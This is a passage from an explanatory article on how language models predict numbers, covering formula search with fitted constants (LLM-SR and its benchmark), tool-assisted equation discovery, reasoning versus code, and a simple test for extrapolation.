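Anonymous names don't fully rule out recall, because a model might recognise the numbers themselves. Nafar and colleagues suspect this happened, based on indirect evidence that extra anonymous inputs helped the language models more than the inputs' importance seemed to justify. Siddiqui and colleagues took a different precaution with a widely used public income dataset, renaming and merging columns and adding noise to the ages. This makes it harder for a model to recall a particular person's record, but the model can still use general knowledge, such as that people with more education tend to earn more.

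### Proposing a formula and fitting its constants

For y = 0.9x, the model could write the formula y = ax + b after seeing the table. A least-squares routine then finds a = 0.9 and b = 0, and a computer evaluates the formula at x = 15 to get 13.5. Because the language model doesn't write the 13.5 itself, it can't drop a digit or copy an output from the table. Predictions beyond the examples then depend on the choice of formula.

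Suppose the model had instead written y = a·sin(x/20), perhaps because the prompt mentioned a pendulum. The best value of a is about 18.46.

| Formula | Typical error from x = −10 to 10 | Prediction at x = 15 (true value 13.5) | Prediction at x = 60 (true value 54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = ax + b | 0 | 13.5 | 54 |
| y = a·sin(x/20) | about 0.06 | 12.58 | about 2.6 |

An error of 0.06 would be easy to miss if the data had the noise used in LIFT, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. At x = 60, the same formula is wrong by more than 50.

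A formula can also fail because it is too flexible. A polynomial of degree 9 includes the straight line as a special case. Fitted to the 201 points with LIFT's noise, it would typically be off by about 0.02 within the range but by about 36 at x = 15, where the straight line would still be off by only about 0.02. The noise leaves small errors in the polynomial's coefficients, and the high powers of x magnify them.

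Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, turned this division of labour into a search:

1. The language model reads a description of the problem and its variables, and writes several formulas as Python functions with blanks for the constants.
2. A numerical optimiser fills in the constants that best fit the data.
3. The program scores each formula by its squared error and stores the good ones.
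4. The next prompt includes two of the stored formulas, and the model tries to improve on them.

They ran about 2,500 rounds of four formulas each, using GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, and compared the results with methods that search for formulas without a language model, including PySR, which evolves a population of formulas by altering and combining them. The table gives squared errors inside and outside the range of the training data, scaled so that always guessing the mean scores 1.

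| Problem | PySR, inside | PySR, outside | GPT-3.5 search, inside | GPT-3.5 search, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator 1 | 0.0009 | 0.3106 | 0.0000005 | 0.0005 |
| Oscillator 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0098 | 0.0000002 | 0.00004 |
| Bacterial growth | 0.0376 | 1.0141 | 0.0214 | 0.0264 |
| Stress in aluminium | 0.0331 | 0.1304 | 0.0210 | 0.0516 |

On bacterial growth, the two methods were about equally accurate inside the range. Outside it, PySR's formula was no better than guessing the mean, while the language model's formula was almost as accurate as it was inside. PySR's formula for the first oscillator is an even clearer example of a very good fit that extrapolates badly. But the language model was not always better. On the second oscillator, Mixtral's formula had an error of 0.0291 outside the range, compared with 0.0015 for uDSR, another conventional method.

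When GPT-3.5 had to write the constants itself, its errors on the second oscillator rose to about 0.38 both inside and outside the range. It was therefore useful for choosing the form of the equation but poor at choosing the constants. Removing the description of the problem also made the results considerably worse, so this approach too relies partly on named quantities.

### Formulas from textbooks and formulas from data

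A model may propose the right equation because the equation was in its training data. Shojaee and colleagues found that their search solved well-known physics equations within 20 rounds, which suggests that the model was reciting them. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes 239 problems that are harder to recite. Some rearrange familiar equations to solve for a different variable, and others add invented terms to familiar equations.

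One of their invented terms for a chemical reaction rate is kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration. With k and β both equal to 1, this is within 1% of the textbook term A² at A = 0.3. At A = 3, the invented term is 0.11, whereas A² is 9. A model that recalled the textbook term would fit measurements at low concentrations but be about 80 times too high at A = 3.

The best method found the correct form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. Every method had larger errors outside the training range, but methods that found the correct form more often tended to predict better there. The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, which are all far behind current language models.

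More recent systems do much better on the problems with invented terms, mainly because of their numerical tools. In *Coupled Harness--Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a small open Qwen model 33 tools that look for patterns, fit formulas and check them. A problem counts as solved only if the formula's output is within 1% of the true value at every test point.

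| System | Problems solved inside the training range |
|---|---|
| Qwen model without the tool library | 0% |
| Original tools in a fixed order, no language model | 43.4% |
| Improved tools in a fixed order, no language model | 77.5% |
| Improved tools, Qwen model not trained to use them | 66.7% |
| Improved tools, Qwen model trained to use them | 79.1% |

The fixed sequence of tools did better than the untrained model choosing among them. With training, the model beat the tools alone by only 1.6 percentage points. However, GPT-5.5 had written the new tools after studying failed attempts on problems from this benchmark. On a separate collection of physics equations, the tools alone solved 62.1% and the trained model with tools solved 63.8%. The model helped more on the hardest equations, raising the share solved from 45% to 51%.

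*RISR* (2026) also reports low scores for a language model searching for formulas on its own. A Qwen coding model solved 7.75% of problems inside the training range and 9.30% outside it, at the same 1% tolerance.

Li and colleagues' full system solved more problems outside the training range (85.3%) than inside it (79.1%). The difference comes from how the test measures error, not from extrapolation being easier. The test allows an error of 1% of the true value, so when that value is 0.0005, the formula must be correct to within 0.000005. Fewer problems had such tiny values outside the range. When the researchers dropped the worst 5% of points in each problem, the scores were 96.1% inside and 95.4% outside. A system with an accurate formula therefore did almost as well outside the range of its data as inside it, unlike the fine-tuned models in LIFT.

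### Written reasoning and running code

Written reasoning doesn't always help a model find a pattern. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with written reasoning on nine sets of puzzles where a model must infer a rule from a few examples. Across 16 models, direct answers were right about 5 percentage points more often.

They found two causes. The models were often bad at stating the rule, and the written reasoning put more text between the examples and the answer. When the models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, longer recitations generally lowered accuracy.

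Only some of the puzzles involved numbers, and none was ordinary regression. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the main comparison left out models trained to reason at length. In a smaller comparison, DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason this way, averaged 26.8%, while four ordinary models answering directly averaged 22.5% to 28.4%. These results are not a sound basis for judging current models. On regression itself, Nafar and colleagues found that asking for an explanation hardly changed the predictions, but they tested this only without examples.

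Running code removes one source of error because the computer does the arithmetic. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) tested six models on 40 kinds of algorithmic problem and found that writing and running a program gave better results than reasoning in words. Code also helps with regression because the program can apply a fitting method to every example.

But the program's predictions depend on the assumptions of its method. In *TopBench* (2026), which tests models on questions that require predictions from tables, DeepSeek wrote code to train a predictive model in more than 60% of cases. Runs that trained such a model did better than runs that didn't, although the language model may also have been more likely to train one on easier questions. The most common choices were logistic regression, which predicts categories, and random forests. A random forest can't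 predict a number outside the range of the values it was trained on, so a language model that runs one would have the same limit because of the forest's method, not because of how the language model itself processes tokens.

Access to code also doesn't mean that a model will use it to fit anything. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes agents that predict how the training of other language models will turn out. The agents can run Python for up to 20 turns, and the study's logs record whether each one fitted a power law, an exponential or a logarithmic curve. Without that record, readers could mistake an agent's guess for a fitted prediction.

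No study yet seems to have directly compared all three approaches on the same numerical functions with queries beyond the examples. We therefore can't infer from the weaknesses of direct answers what a current model would do if it could reason and run code.

### Using the model to sort materials

A language model can also help with a prediction without supplying a number or a formula. Jang, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MOTIF* on 753 layered perovskites, crystals in which organic molecules separate thin inorganic sheets. The task, repeated for six chemical families, was to predict the bandgap of materials whose organic molecules belonged to a family missing from the training data.

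In the best direct prompting method, the language model criticised and revised its own estimates. Its average error was 0.461 electronvolts, compared with 0.122 for a conventional combination of nearest neighbours and boosted trees. The published spread of bandgaps in each family implies that always guessing the training average would have given an error of at most about 0.40, so even the best direct method did worse than that.

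Jang and colleagues then used a language model only to classify the organic molecules by properties such as size, polarity and flexibility. For each way of grouping the materials, a statistical test selected the inputs whose relationship with the bandgap was similar across groups, and the conventional methods used only those inputs. The system kept a grouping only if it improved predictions within the training data. This lowered the average error to 0.111, although it worsened predictions for two of the six families.

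The language model's groupings may not have been necessary. In a stricter test, they reduced the error from 0.1233 to 0.1174. A conventional procedure for selecting inputs reached 0.1169, and groups defined by experts reached 0.1190.

This task also differs from extrapolation along a number line, because the correct bandgaps for a new chemical family may lie well within the range of the training outputs. The conventional methods here, nearest neighbours and boosted trees, could not have continued a steadily rising function beyond the training range.

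### How to test a predictor

A small test can show whether any of these approaches works on a given task. It should include a gap, both ends and at least one rising function:

1. Generate y = 0.9x and y = 0.09x² for x from −15 to 15 in steps of 0.1.
2. Use the points from −10 to −3 and from 3 to 10 as examples, but set aside every tenth one for testing.
3. Ask for predictions at those points, in the gap between −3 and 3, and at both ends, from −15 to −10 and from 10 to 15.
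4. Give the same examples to a nearest-neighbour rule and a straight-line fit.
5. Report the errors for each region separately.

The two simple methods should have roughly these average errors:

| Test region | y = 0.9x, nearest neighbour | y = 0.9x, straight line | y = 0.09x², nearest neighbour | y = 0.09x², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the examples | 0.09 | 0 | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| In the gap | 1.4 | 0 | 0.55 | 3.9 |
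| At both ends | 2.3 | 0 | 5.4 | 10.2 |

A predictor that scores about 2.3 at the ends of the line and 5.4 at the ends of the parabola does no better than repeating the outermost example. One that does well on the line but badly on the parabola may only be biased toward straight lines. Neither problem can be detected from errors within the range of the examples.

It helps to count how many predictions exactly match an example output before averaging any of them. Multiplying all the outputs by 1.0373 and keeping four decimals makes chance matches rare.

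It helps to run the test with a direct answer, with written reasoning and with code, and to save any code the model runs. If the real task has named quantities, it also helps to run the test on the examples with and without the names, and once with the names but no examples.
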